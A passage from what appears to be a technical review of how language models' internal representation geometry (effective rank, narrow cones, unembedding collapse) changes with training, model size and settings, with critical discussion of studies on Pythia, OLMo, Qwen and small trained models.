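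Pythia-6.9B also shows the conflict between the two meanings of compression most clearly. In the checkpoints that Li and colleagues measured, its effective rank was lower when its SciQ accuracy was higher, with a correlation of −0.89, the strongest among the models they tested. The model therefore compressed as it improved when measured by effective rank, but kept expanding when measured by information about tokens. Both results can be true because effective rank describes the overall cloud of last-token representations in one layer, while complexity describes how tightly the occurrences of each token cluster within all layers. Despite the similar names, the two papers do not confirm each other.

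Conklin and colleagues plotted 75 released models on the same diagram and found them all near the optimum. The models lie even closer to it when the input and output labels are sequences of three or four tokens instead of single tokens. This closeness is weak evidence of a general law because most such sequences are rare. The estimates for both input and output therefore rest on few examples and can be inflated together. With four-token sequences, some models appeared to cross the theoretical limit, which the researchers attributed to sparse data.

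### Where trained models end up

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, compared trained and untrained networks layer by layer. They used 96 long documents, cut to at most 16,384 tokens, and removed the first few tokens and any others with extremely long vectors. For each document and layer they computed the covariance C of the token vectors around the document's own mean, and the distance δ from that mean to the mean of the other documents. Two numbers summarise the result. One, $d_C$, is the participation ratio of the tokens within one document. The other compares the distance between documents with the spread inside them:

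$$u=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}C^2}}$$

A large u means that documents occupy clearly separate places. An offset shared by all documents cancels out of both.

The researchers made 156 networks by replacing the weights inside the layers of trained models with random ones at various scales. With small weights, u usually grew with depth while $d_C$ shrank, so each document collapsed into its own tight cluster. With large weights, the documents usually merged and their tokens spread over many directions. This agrees with the theoretical prediction that geometry before training depends on the scale of the weights. The networks kept their trained embeddings, so this is not a test of fully untrained models.

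Eight trained models from five families were much more alike than untrained networks, although their hidden widths ranged from 1,536 to 5,120 and they came from four institutions with different training texts and recipes. In the deeper half of the network, all eight settled near u = 1.08 and $d_C$ = 117. They typically differed from the group's centre by a factor of about 1.2, compared with factors of 2 to 25 for the untrained groups. By this measure, different kinds of training led to nearly the same geometry.

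Pythia-1.4B, which was not among the eight models, weakens that conclusion. It ended training at u = 0.63 and $d_C$ = 27, less than a quarter of the others' participation ratio. Song and colleagues warn against comparing the values directly because the input lengths differ. Pythia reads at most 2,048 tokens, but the sampling formula of Chun and colleagues predicts that measuring 2,048 independent tokens would lower a true value of 117 only to about 110. Tokens in one document are not independent, and a longer document covers more topics, so length may explain more of the gap than the formula predicts. Measuring the eight models on 2,048 tokens would show how much.

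Song and colleagues followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. Before training, when the weights were random, the model's deeper layers were already in the region that trained models occupy. These layers then left the region, and between steps 256 and 512 the share of documents and layers inside it jumped from almost zero to a large majority. The researchers note that the early changes in $d_C$ resemble the initial fall and rise in effective rank that Li and colleagues found.

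They describe the jump as a phase transition, like the sudden freezing of a liquid. Part of their evidence comes from a model of how u and $d_C$ change from one layer to the next:

$$v_{t+1}=\alpha v_t+F(x_t)+\text{noise}$$

$x_t$ is the position at layer t on logarithmic axes, $v_t$ is the last step, and F is the average push at that position. In the untrained group α was 0.29, so each step tended to continue in the direction of the previous one. In the trained group α was about 0, and in Pythia it dropped to near 0 in the same interval as the jump. Under the fitted equation, differences between trajectories near the point where the trained models settle grow by about 2% per layer in untrained networks and shrink by about 1% per layer in trained ones. Over 40 layers, these differences would more than double in the untrained networks and shrink by about a third in the trained ones.

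The change in Pythia is large, but the evidence that it is abrupt comes from only one training run, with no measurements between steps 256 and 512. A smooth change over those 256 steps would look the same. Denser checkpoints from several runs, in models of different sizes, would show whether the change becomes sharper with size, as it should in a phase transition.

### Gradients early and late in training

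*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* reports that gradients concentrate along a few directions and that this concentration also changed during training. Its checkpoint experiments cover a wider range of models than the studies of OLMo-2 and Pythia, including EuroBERT and ModernCamemBERT, which learn to fill in hidden words, and Pythia, SmolLM2, OLMo-1B and Gaperon-1.5B, which predict the next token. The directions came from activations in the first 30% of training, and the measure of concentration is the ratio of the gradient's energy along them to its energy along the same number of perpendicular directions.

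The ratio was often above 10 early in training, and it later fell in many layers. At the input to the last layer, it dropped from 18.6 to 1.7 in EuroBERT-210M and from 66 to 27 in OLMo-1B. But in ModernCamemBERT, it rose in the first and middle layers. The directions always come from early training, so a falling ratio could also mean that the important directions moved.

High ratios are also less informative than they look. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products, each of an error and the activation that entered the matrix. If errors and activations were unrelated, the gradient's energy along any direction would be proportional to the variance of the activations along that direction. The chosen directions are those with the most variance, so the ratio would be high even if gradients had no tendency to align with them. Dividing out this variance would make the comparison a stronger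 test of the theory.

The contrast between model families was clearer in token embeddings. In Pythia and SmolLM2, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less between checkpoints than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the token's average position. In EuroBERT, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. EuroBERT's different training objective or the balance of languages in its training text could explain the difference. Hidden representations may not follow the same pattern.

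### What a single run cannot separate

The evidence for the three phases of effective rank comes from two model families, Pythia and OLMo-2. All Pythia sizes were trained on the same text in the same order with the same settings, so agreement among them is closer to one experiment at several scales than to several independent experiments. OLMo-2 differs in its training text and normalisation, but both families use the AdamW optimiser and cross-entropy loss. Li and colleagues studied one training run per model. Their error bars come from measuring different subsets of text, so they do not include variation between random seeds.

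The learning rate, the loss and the geometry all change together during a run. The initial collapse occurs as the learning rate rises, and most of the later changes occur as the learning rate declines, following a cosine curve in Pythia and a straight line in OLMo-2. Smaller steps could themselves change how spread out the representations are. Researchers could test this by restarting a run from a checkpoint at the end of the expansion, once with the usual decline and once with a constant learning rate. If effective rank fell in both runs, the declining learning rate would not be necessary for compression.

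Correlations across checkpoints also require caution. In the Pythia models, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank ranged from −0.64 to −0.89. Accuracy rises during most of training, so anything that mostly falls over the same period will correlate negatively with it. In the expansion phase, accuracy and effective rank rose together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that low rank makes a model accurate.

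Lee and colleagues shuffled the words of their test sentences for Pythia and found that a relationship can hold at every checkpoint while its cause changes. None of the studies of effective rank included such a control, so the expansion that accompanies memorised phrases could have a different cause from any later expansion, such as the one in OLMo-2 7B.

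## Small models trained from scratch compared with larger ones

Researchers who train their own small models can change one condition at a time, but their findings about geometry apply to released models only if representations in both kinds of model lose spread in the same way. Liu and colleagues compared released models of several sizes, then trained four small models to test whether size itself caused the differences.

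### Narrow cones by model size

Liu and colleagues ran 100 texts from WikiText-103 through each model and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens within a text, layer by layer. In the deep layers of GPT-2 small, almost all the similarities were close to 1. In Qwen3-0.6B they also rose with depth, but less extremely. In the much larger GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, they stayed moderate or declined slowly after an early rise. The same trend with size appeared in Qwen1, Qwen2.5 and Bloom, and it held when the test texts were film reviews or medical questions.

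To compare models by a single number, the researchers again used the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average cosine. It measures a trend, not how narrow the cone is, as two invented models with four layers show:

| Average cosine in layers 1 to 4 | Rank correlation with depth |
|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | −1 |

The first model has practically no cone but gets the highest possible score for condensation, while the second has a very narrow cone in every layer and gets the lowest. Liu and colleagues consider the score's independence from absolute scale an advantage, because the score separates small models from large ones more clearly than the average cosine of the last few layers does. They also report that average, which shows the same trend with smaller differences. So small models do seem to have narrower cones near the output, but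 the correlation exaggerates the contrast.

In large models, the vectors may also crowd into a narrow cone and then spread out again in later layers. Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 in Qwen3-8B at the layer where its languages overlapped most. A model whose vectors crowd together early and then spread out over many layers would have a negative rank correlation, even if the cone in its middle layers were as narrow as GPT-2's.

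Larger models are usually wider, and random vectors in a wider space are closer to perpendicular. Liu and colleagues calculated the possible effect of increasing GPT-2's 768 coordinates to GPT-2 XL's 1,600. Repeating existing coordinates leaves the cosine between two vectors unchanged. If the original vectors have length 1, adding independent random coordinates with variance 1 divides the cosine by about 832. But that factor comes mostly from the choice of scale, because the coordinates of such short vectors are tiny compared with the added noise. If the original coordinates also had variance 1, a cosine of 1 would fall only to 768/1,600, or 0.48. In a real model, the offset shared by all vectors can grow along with their spread, in which case extra width doesn't change the average cosine.

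### Four models that differ only in feed-forward width

Released models of different sizes differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues trained four GPT-2-like models that differed only in the width of their feed-forward layers. All four had the same number of layers, hidden width and training settings, and trained on the same data, 1 billion tokens of educational web pages. The models with wider feed-forward layers showed less condensation, both in the distributions of cosine similarity and in the rank correlation.

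This is the best evidence that a larger model can have a weaker cone for reasons other than its text, depth or hidden width. However, the four models were trained for only about 1,900 steps (1 billion tokens at 524,288 tokens per step), and the peak learning rate was a fifth of the one the researchers later used to pretrain Qwen3-0.6B. The models may therefore have stayed fairly close to their random starting weights.

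Feed-forward width also matters before training. Each output coordinate of a feed-forward part is a sum with one term for every entry of its internal vector. If the random weights have the same spread in all four models, doubling the length of that vector doubles the variance of the output, so the feed-forward parts contribute more relative to attention. Some of the difference between the four models could therefore already be present at initialisation. Measuring the models at step 0 would show how much of it came from training.

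### Whether the cone comes before training or during it

Liu and colleagues found that the correlation between depth and similarity in OLMo-3 7B was highest at initialisation, and concluded that condensation is present from the start and that pretraining counteracts it. Two findings from other checkpoints seem to contradict this. Li and colleagues found that effective rank falls during learning-rate warm-up, so training appears to begin with a collapse. Machina and Mercer found that Pythia-70M entered a narrow cone during training.

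The conflict with effective rank disappears because a common offset raises the average cosine but not the centred effective rank, so the two can change independently. Centring the tokens of each text would leave the rank correlation almost nothing to measure. These invented values for a network with four layers fit all the reported trends:

| Checkpoint | Average cosine in layers 1 to 4 | Rank correlation with depth | Effective rank of the last layer, centred |
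|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | 1 | 500 |
| End of warm-up | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.8 | 50 |
| End of training | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 | −1 | 150 |

From the first checkpoint to the second, the cone becomes much narrower and the last layer loses nine tenths of its effective rank, even though the rank correlation falls, which by itself would suggest a weaker cone. The two studies also differ in the tokens they compared. Liu and colleagues compared tokens within one text, while Li and colleagues compared the last tokens of different texts.

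The result for Pythia-70M is harder to reconcile with the one for OLMo-3 7B, because Machina and Mercer measured the cone itself and found it near the output. Liu and colleagues followed the training of only one released model, OLMo-3 7B, which has 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. Both results can be true if training creates a cone near the output of small models but not of large ones.

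The rising trend in OLMo-3 also does not show whether the untrained network had a narrow cone, since that depends on the scale of its random weights, as in the averaging example. Measuring the average cosine at step 0 and at the end of training in a small and a large Pythia model would settle most of the disagreement.

### Distillation and a loss that spreads the vectors

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. Both groups showed nearly the same trend in cosine similarity. The researchers argue that this is expected because a distillation loss compares only the small and large models' output probabilities, and many different arrangements of hidden representations can produce the same probabilities.

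The argument is sound, but the experiment is a weak test of it. DeepSeek made its distilled Qwen models by fine-tuning existing Qwen models on text written by DeepSeek-R1, so the distilled models inherited the geometry of those existing models. The result shows that this fine-tuning left the geometry mostly in place, but leaves open whether a small model trained from random weights on a teacher's probabilities would develop the same cone.

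Since distillation did not help, Liu and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards larger angles between tokens:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{train}}+\lambda\,\ln\sum_{i\neq j}\exp\Big(-\frac{\theta_{ij}}{\pi\tau}\Big)$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the vectors of tokens i and j in the same text, and the term combines the results from all layers. The weight λ was 0.1 and the temperature τ was 1. Averaging over pairs instead of summing only shifts the loss by a constant. The logarithm is then 0 when all the vectors are parallel and −0.5 when they are all at right angles. Two tight bunches pointing in opposite directions give −0.38, so the loss distinguishes them from an even spread, whereas the average cosine is about the same for both.

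Vectors spread evenly over just ten dimensions give about −0.49, close to the best value. The loss therefore penalizes a narrow cone but barely rewards a high effective rank. If it improves a model, that is not evidence that the model needed more dimensions.

The researchers first continued training four released models on 200 million tokens of WikiText-103, with three random seeds for each setting. The scores are averages over ten language tests:

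| Model | Before | Ordinary loss | With the dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.68 |

In GPT-2, the dispersion loss visibly widened the distribution of cosines, while the ordinary loss hardly changed it. The dispersion loss consistently improved scores, but weighting it more heavily did not increase the gain. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered GPT-2's average to 35.29. Periodically resetting the token embeddings, a method designed for another purpose, gave an average of 35.36. Li et al. (2026), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, also improved perplexity with a loss term that pushes representations apart.

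Liu and colleagues then pretrained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens of C4. The average score on ten tests was 34.84 with the ordinary loss and 36.01 with the dispersion loss, a gain of 1.17 points. Scores fell on four of the tests, including WinoGrande, a test of common sense, which fell by 3.5 points. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by 7.4 points. The average gain over the other nine tests was about 0.5 points.

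That gain is too small to establish much from one run of each kind. Eight of the ten scores in each run are multiples of 0.5, which would be consistent with 200 questions per test. If so, the choice of questions alone would give each average a standard error of about 1 point, although using the same questions in both runs removes part of that error from the comparison. Liu and colleagues call the improvement modest. The experiments therefore weakly support the hypothesis that large models predict better because their vectors spread out more.

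### The early fall in rank

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, compared Pythia with small models trained on artificial tasks. The six small models were GPT-2-style and had 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each learned eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication. The tasks used a vocabulary of 41 characters. For each task, Billa tracked the effective rank of the last layer's representations of 200 examples.

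In every small model and task, the rank dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. Three Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on seven sets of test texts, ranging from arithmetic prompts to ordinary passages. Their rank fell 50–90% by steps 32 to 256, then partly recovered. Step counts can't be compared directly between the two groups, because a Pythia step covers far more text.

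The depth of the fall depended on the task. On modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after a division), the minimum was about 2 in models of every size, while on multiplication it was higher in larger models. Billa suggests that the minimum reflects the number of dimensions a task requires, since remainders can be arranged on a circle, which needs two dimensions. But the models reached the minimum thousands of steps before they could solve the medium and hard versions of the task. A simpler explanation is that at that point they had learned little more than which characters are common in answers.

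Billa's effective rank uses singular values instead of variance shares, and its formula does not subtract the mean. For example, if 200 vectors vary equally in 50 directions and share an offset as long as their spread, this rank is about 45. With an offset ten times as long, it is about 10, although the variation around the mean is the same. The early fall in the small models could therefore be partly due to the vectors forming a cone around a shared offset. Repeating the calculation with centred data would show how much of the fall remains without that offset.

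The 160M and 2.8B Pythia models reached similar minima. On six of the seven sets, the 2.8B model's minimum was within 4 to 22% of the 160M model's, and usually slightly lower. On the other set, which had only 16 prompts, the difference was 41%. These figures don't compare Pythia with the models trained on artificial tasks.

Part of the agreement probably comes from the test texts. Ordinary passages gave the highest rank and arithmetic prompts one of the lowest, as expected from how varied their tokens are. The correlation between the two Pythia models' rank orderings of the seven sets was above 0.92 at 71 of 72 checkpoints, with the exception of step 32, near the bottom of the collapse. The orderings already matched when the weights were random, so a shared course of training isn't needed to explain most of this agreement.

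### Different recoveries

In the models trained on artificial tasks, the last layer lost the most rank and recovered the least. On modular arithmetic, at the low point, the 25-million-parameter model had a rank of 14.8 in its first layer and 2.3 in its last. This order held in all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa checked. Once a model could solve a task, its middle layers had regained rank, but its last layer was still compressed.

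Many released decoders have the reverse profile for the tokens of one text, with the lowest uncentred entropy in the middle layers, mainly because of the first token's massive activation. The small models need fewer distinctions at the output than a language model does, because they predict one of 41 characters rather than one of tens of thousands of tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, the last layer's rank on ordinary passages was 520 after 100,000 steps and still 484 at the end of training.

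Billa also proposes the fall and recovery in rank as an early sign that a model is about to learn a hard task. On logical deduction puzzles, Pythia-2.8B's rank had recovered by step 1,000, and its accuracy rose from zero at step 10,000 to 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. But Pythia-410M went through a similar fall and recovery on the same prompts and never learned the task. Its accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. The fall comes before almost everything else in training, including late skills, so it does not predict which skills will follow.

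Just before the small models reached 50% accuracy on a task of medium difficulty, a simple classifier could read 70–99% of the answer characters from their last layer, despite its low rank. For copying and reversing, this was often far more than the models could produce themselves. For addition, the gap may be an effect of scoring, because the classifier was scored on each character and the model only on complete answers. At 75% accuracy per digit, 42% of three-digit answers and 56% of two-digit answers would be fully correct, and the smallest model scored 43%.

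### Networks with random layers

Low-dimensional representations can form even when the layers between input and output are never trained. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze those layers at their random starting weights and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding matrix. With two layers and a hidden width of 1,024, these networks solved modular addition, ten-digit addition, retrieval of a marked item and bracket matching with 100% accuracy. In modular addition, the learned embeddings formed a circle, as they do in fully trained models.

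Zhong and Andreas measured how much of the variance the ten strongest principal directions held. These are the values in the last layer:

| Task | All weights trained | Only embeddings and unembedding trained |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 13.8% | 44.7% |
| Ten-digit addition | 87.3% | 63.5% |
| Retrieving a marked item | 47.7% | 21.5% |
| Matching brackets | 98.2% | 80.9% |
| Memorising random number pairs | 23.4% | 24.7% |
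| Predicting children's stories | 17.6% | 31.7% |

Zhong and Andreas attribute the frozen networks' success to "subspace selection", in which the embeddings steer the computation into a few directions where the random layers already do what the task requires. The high shares fit this explanation, but training the inner layers had no consistent effect on concentration. It made representations more concentrated on three tasks and less concentrated on modular addition and story prediction, and made little difference on memorisation. The task affected the shares more than the training method did. Bracket matching, with a vocabulary of four symbols, had by far the most concentrated representations under both methods.

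For language, the concentration was moderate. In the story models, which had a hidden width of 512, the effective rank can still be as high as about 270 if ten directions hold 31.7% of the variance. The frozen network predicted much worse than the fully trained one, which had a loss of 1.35. Its loss of 2.64 was about the same as that of a fully trained network with a width of 32. In another experiment, frozen networks imitated small random transformers, and their error grew sharply as the target's width rose from 12 to 32. Both results suggest that trained embeddings can supply only a limited number of useful directions, and that language needs more.

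Training the inner layers also affects how variance lines up with the model's own coordinates. The ten most variable coordinates held up to 16.4% of the variance in the fully trained story models but about 3% in the frozen ones, close to the 2% they would hold if all 512 coordinates varied equally. Rogue dimensions are a stronger form of this alignment and may also require training the inner layers.

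### Size and the directions used for prediction

Two sets of representations with the same effective rank can differ in whether their main directions help the model predict. Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, tested whether the distances between representations match their distances in the subspace that the unembedding matrix uses. Representations passed only if the match was better than with random subspaces of the same dimension. In seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the middle layers clearly passed.

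In late layers, the match depended on model size. It weakened during training in Pythia models with a width of up to 1,024, even while the loss kept improving, but remained in models at least 2,048 wide. Xu traced the weakening to a few dominant directions that drifted away from those the unembedding matrix uses. Removing the dominant directions restored the match, so the small models still had the predictive structure.

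This boundary differs from the one for narrow cones. Pythia-410M, with a width of 1,024, falls on the small side here, but Machina and Mercer found its unembedding matrix nearly isotropic. It is also unclear how firm the boundary is, because Xu later rewrote the paper as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* and dropped the claim about scale from the main text.

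The new version asks which changes to the final hidden representation alter the prediction. Let $\Delta_t$ be the change in the score of token t, $p_t$ its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. Xu compares two quantities:

$$D=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'}(\Delta_t-\Delta_{t'})^2,\qquad F=\frac12\sum_{t<t'}p_t\,p_{t'}(\Delta_t-\Delta_{t'})^2$$

D measures how far the scores move and counts every pair of tokens equally. F approximates the change in the predicted probabilities, so only pairs of likely tokens matter. If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half, raising one score by ε and lowering the other by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. The same change to two very unlikely tokens gives the same D but an F of almost zero.

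Xu then altered the representation along the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. This moved the scores less than random changes of equal length did, but changed the predictions several times as much on average. The result held in all ten models tested, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B. In every model, deleting the weakest 5, 10 or 20% of the directions also increased the loss more than deleting random ones did. The extra loss varied widely between texts, and a tenth of them accounted for most of it.

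In both small and large models, therefore, directions that contribute little to the overall spread can determine the choice among the most likely next tokens, and effective rank does not capture this. The result concerns directions of the unembedding matrix, which may differ from the directions along which hidden representations vary least. Still, it fits the finding by Li and colleagues that the 50 directions with the most variance were almost useless on their own for science questions.

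*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also separates the part of the representation that serves prediction from the rest. It reports that the effective rank of the predictive part stays roughly constant as models grow, while the extra dimensions go to the rest. A count of dimensions over the whole representation could therefore rise with model size even though prediction at the output uses no more directions. The paper also finds that the effective rank of the predictive part depends on the prompts, so models of different sizes need to be compared on the same text.

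### Which kinds of collapse they share

Small models trained from scratch and released models share the early fall in rank. It occurs on artificial tasks and on ordinary text, in models with 405,000 to billions of parameters. All these models are transformers trained with AdamW and cross-entropy, so the fall could depend on any of those choices. Small models are reasonable for studying how the fall begins, but they are poor predictors of how much rank returns or in which layers, because these depend on the task and the vocabulary.

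Narrow cones are common in small released models, but in the models Liu and colleagues trained, they weakened as the feed-forward parts grew. The cone near the output is therefore likely to be narrower in a small model than in a larger one, although both may have a strong common offset in their middle layers. Researchers who use a small model to develop a method based on cosine similarity should test it again on their target model, with and without centring.

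Estimates of intrinsic dimension are around ten in large released models, but none exist yet for small models trained from scratch. Liu and colleagues measured angles, while Billa used principal directions, as did Zhong and Andreas. None of them estimated dimension from distances between neighbours. Applying the same estimator to the same sentences in both kinds of model would allow a direct comparison.

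## Experiments that vary the data, the optimiser or the loss

The geometry of a model's final hidden representations can change without changing a single prediction. Let h be the final hidden representation after normalisation, W the unembedding matrix and A any invertible matrix. Then

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah)=Wh$$

and every token keeps its score. If the vectors span all d dimensions, we can choose A so that the average of $(Ah)(Ah)^\top$ is the identity matrix. The mean vector then has a squared length of at most 1, while the squared lengths of the vectors average d. The average cosine similarity is therefore at most about 1/d, or 0.0013 for a width of 768, and the centred effective rank is at least d − 1. Both the narrow cone and the low effective rank are gone.

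Cross-entropy is the same for both versions of the model, so which one training produces must also depend on the starting weights, the optimiser and the limits set by the architecture. The argument covers only the last step of the computation, because earlier layers contain non-linear functions. Both versions also have the same true intrinsic dimension. But the argument is a good reason to expect training settings to affect geometry, even in models that predict equally well.

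### Late decline in small Pythia models

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, linked the geometry of small models to a drop in performance. Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters reached their lowest loss before training ended and then got worse, which is called saturation. Between its best and final checkpoints, Pythia-160M's accuracy on the science questions in SciQ fell from 79.6% to 73.4%.

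The singular values of the unembedding matrix had been growing more equal, and then one abruptly became much larger than the rest. At about the same time, the average cosine similarity between the last layer's hidden representations rose abruptly.

The proposed explanation starts from the hidden width. Suppose we put a model's log-probabilities into a table with one row per context and one column per vocabulary token:

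$$\ln P = HW^\top - z\,\mathbf 1^\top$$

H contains the final hidden representations, and z contains the logarithm of softmax's normalising sum for each context. The first term has rank at most d and the second has rank 1, so the table of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1. If the true log-probabilities have a higher rank, no model of width d can match them exactly. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

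Godey and colleagues froze several larger models and trained new unembedding matrices of limited rank on about 150 million tokens. Predictions became noticeably worse once the limit fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. The hidden representations stayed fixed, so the limit on rank must have caused the decline. However, those representations had developed in wide models without this limit. A model that was narrow from the start could learn to put the most useful information into fewer directions, so the threshold may be lower for small models.

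The researchers also built a table of next-token probabilities from counts of five-token sequences. Approximating it with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000. These figures don't show how wide a model has to be, because the softmax bottleneck limits the rank of log-probabilities, and softmax can turn low-rank scores into high-rank probabilities. Suppose the unembedding vectors of 1,000 tokens are evenly spaced around a circle, and each of 1,000 contexts has a hidden representation that points at a different token's vector. The scores have rank 2, but if the vectors are long enough, each context gives its token a probability near 1, and the table of probabilities has rank 1,000.

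The bottleneck can't explain saturation by itself, because a model's width is the same throughout training. A fixed width can limit how low the loss gets, but it can't make the loss rise again. The best checkpoint shows that the same network can predict better than it does at the end, so something during training must also move the weights away from that better solution.

Godey and colleagues count Pythia-410M among the models whose loss rises late in training, but they found the cone in the last layer only in models with 160 million parameters or fewer, and the abrupt change in singular values only in models smaller than 410 million. If the late rise in Pythia-410M's loss is real, saturation can happen without the cone or the abrupt change.

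### A matched model without the decline

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo-style model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The one architectural difference they name is that Pythia applies the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer in parallel to the same input, while the OLMo-style model applies the feed-forward part to the output of attention.

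Late in training, Pythia-14M's loss rose and the effective rank of its unembedding matrix dropped sharply. Neither happened in the OLMo version, so saturation is not inevitable in a model this small, even with very long training. The researchers suspect that parallel attention caused the difference, but they also found a much larger leading singular value in Pythia's unembedding matrix, and they compared only one run of each model. Training a version with parallel attention, using the same code and several random seeds, would test their suspicion.

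They then trained the OLMo version on only 8 billion tokens, with small batches. This time the effective rank gradually fell much lower, but the loss did not rise. So a low-rank unembedding matrix is not enough to cause saturation, at least in a run this short. Pythia-14M was trained on 300 billion tokens, nearly 40 times as many, so the experiment doesn't rule out harm from low rank later in training.

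### 108 models with different training settings

Kulkarni and colleagues also trained 108 models on the Pile to find out which settings affect the unembedding matrix. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and hidden widths of 64 to 768. All had six layers, so the larger ones were wider but not deeper. For each of the six sizes, the researchers varied one setting at a time, but some settings brought other changes with them:

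| Setting | Values | What changed with it | Effective rank of the unembedding matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 | how quickly all weights shrink | higher with stronger decay |
| Batch size | 32 to 512 texts | 16 times fewer steps | higher with larger batches |
| Training tokens | 8 to 128 billion | 16 times larger batches | higher with more tokens |
| Peak learning rate | 0.1, 1 or 10 times the usual rate | size of every step | little change |
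| Final learning rate | 0, 1 or 10% of the peak | size of the last steps | highest at 10% |

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate η, decay λ and an update u from the optimiser, a weight w becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w+\eta\,u$$

If u is constant, w settles at u/λ, where growth and decay balance. Weaker decay therefore lets the unembedding vectors of rare tokens drift further in their common direction. In the experiments, a decay of 0.01 substantially lowered the effective rank and raised the average cosine similarity of the unembedding vectors. u/λ does not depend on the learning rate, and changing the learning rate had little effect on effective rank. The formula is only a rough guide because real updates vary from step to step.

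The two smallest model sizes predicted best with weak weight decay, although it gave them the most collapsed unembedding matrices. Larger models predicted better with moderately stronger decay. Low rank did have a practical drawback. Rounding the weights to save memory made predictions much worse in the 4-million-parameter models trained with weak decay, which had predicted well before rounding.

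With 8 billion tokens, a batch size of 32 gives about 122,000 training steps and a batch size of 512 gives only about 7,600, so larger batches might preserve rank simply by keeping the matrix closer to its random starting values. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the shortest and longest runs in the experiment with different amounts of text both took about 122,000 steps, and the longest still ended with a higher rank. The longest run used 16 times as much text and batches 16 times as large. Batch size is the only factor that changed in both experiments, so it is the simplest explanation for both results. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradient of a small batch and push many unembedding vectors in similar directions.

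Across all 108 models, those with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss (rank correlation −0.70). When the researchers controlled for the training settings, the correlation shrank to −0.13 and was no longer significant. Most of the original relationship therefore came from differences in training settings and model size that affected both rank and loss. The researchers did not manipulate rank directly, and they warn that 18 models per size are too few for firm conclusions.

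These effective ranks come from singular values, not variance shares. The standard 4-million-parameter model had an effective rank of 31 out of 64, or 49% of its width. Its unembedding vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, so a single direction must have held most of their squared length. The paper defines IsoScore differently from Rudman and colleagues, as the logarithm of the effective rank from variance shares divided by the logarithm of the width. If the reported score of 0.17 uses this definition, the effective rank from variance shares was about 2.

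### What happened to the hidden states

These results all describe weights. Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the last layer's hidden states for the last token in each text. These had higher effective ranks and low cosine similarities, and varied much less between settings. Batch size had hardly any effect on either measure, but stronger weight decay raised the effective rank. Ending training with a higher learning rate raised the rank of the unembedding matrix but lowered that of the hidden states.

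The optimiser can reshape the unembedding matrix and leave the hidden states nearly unchanged, or move the two in opposite directions. The matrix and the hidden states collapsed together in the small Pythia models, but mostly did not in the 108 OLMo-style models. The comparison covers only the last layer, so the optimiser could have larger effects on the middle layers, where released models usually have their strongest common offset.

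A smaller experiment in the same paper provides the comparison that Machina and Mercer had called for, between models with and without shared embedding and unembedding matrices:

| Parameters | Average cosine, separate matrices | Average cosine, shared matrix | Effective rank, separate | Effective rank, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.91 | 0.87 | 49% | 56% |
| 28 million | 0.79 | 0.69 | 74% | 81% |
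| 75 million | 0.66 | 0.56 | 85% | 88% |

Sharing one matrix between the embedding and unembedding made the unembedding vectors more isotropic, the opposite of what Machina and Mercer had suggested. The loss differed by at most 0.1 between the two versions of each model. Width had a larger effect than sharing. Among models with separate matrices, the average cosine fell from 0.91 in the smallest to 0.66 in the largest. The learning rate also varied with model size, but it had little effect on rank, so it is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

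Changing the training text from the Pile to C4 made little difference to the unembedding matrix. The average cosine fell from 0.91 to 0.87 in the 4-million-parameter model, and it fell from 0.79 to 0.76 in the 28-million-parameter model. Both collections consist mainly of English text with similar word frequencies, so this is a weak test of whether the training data matters.

### Natural and synthetic text

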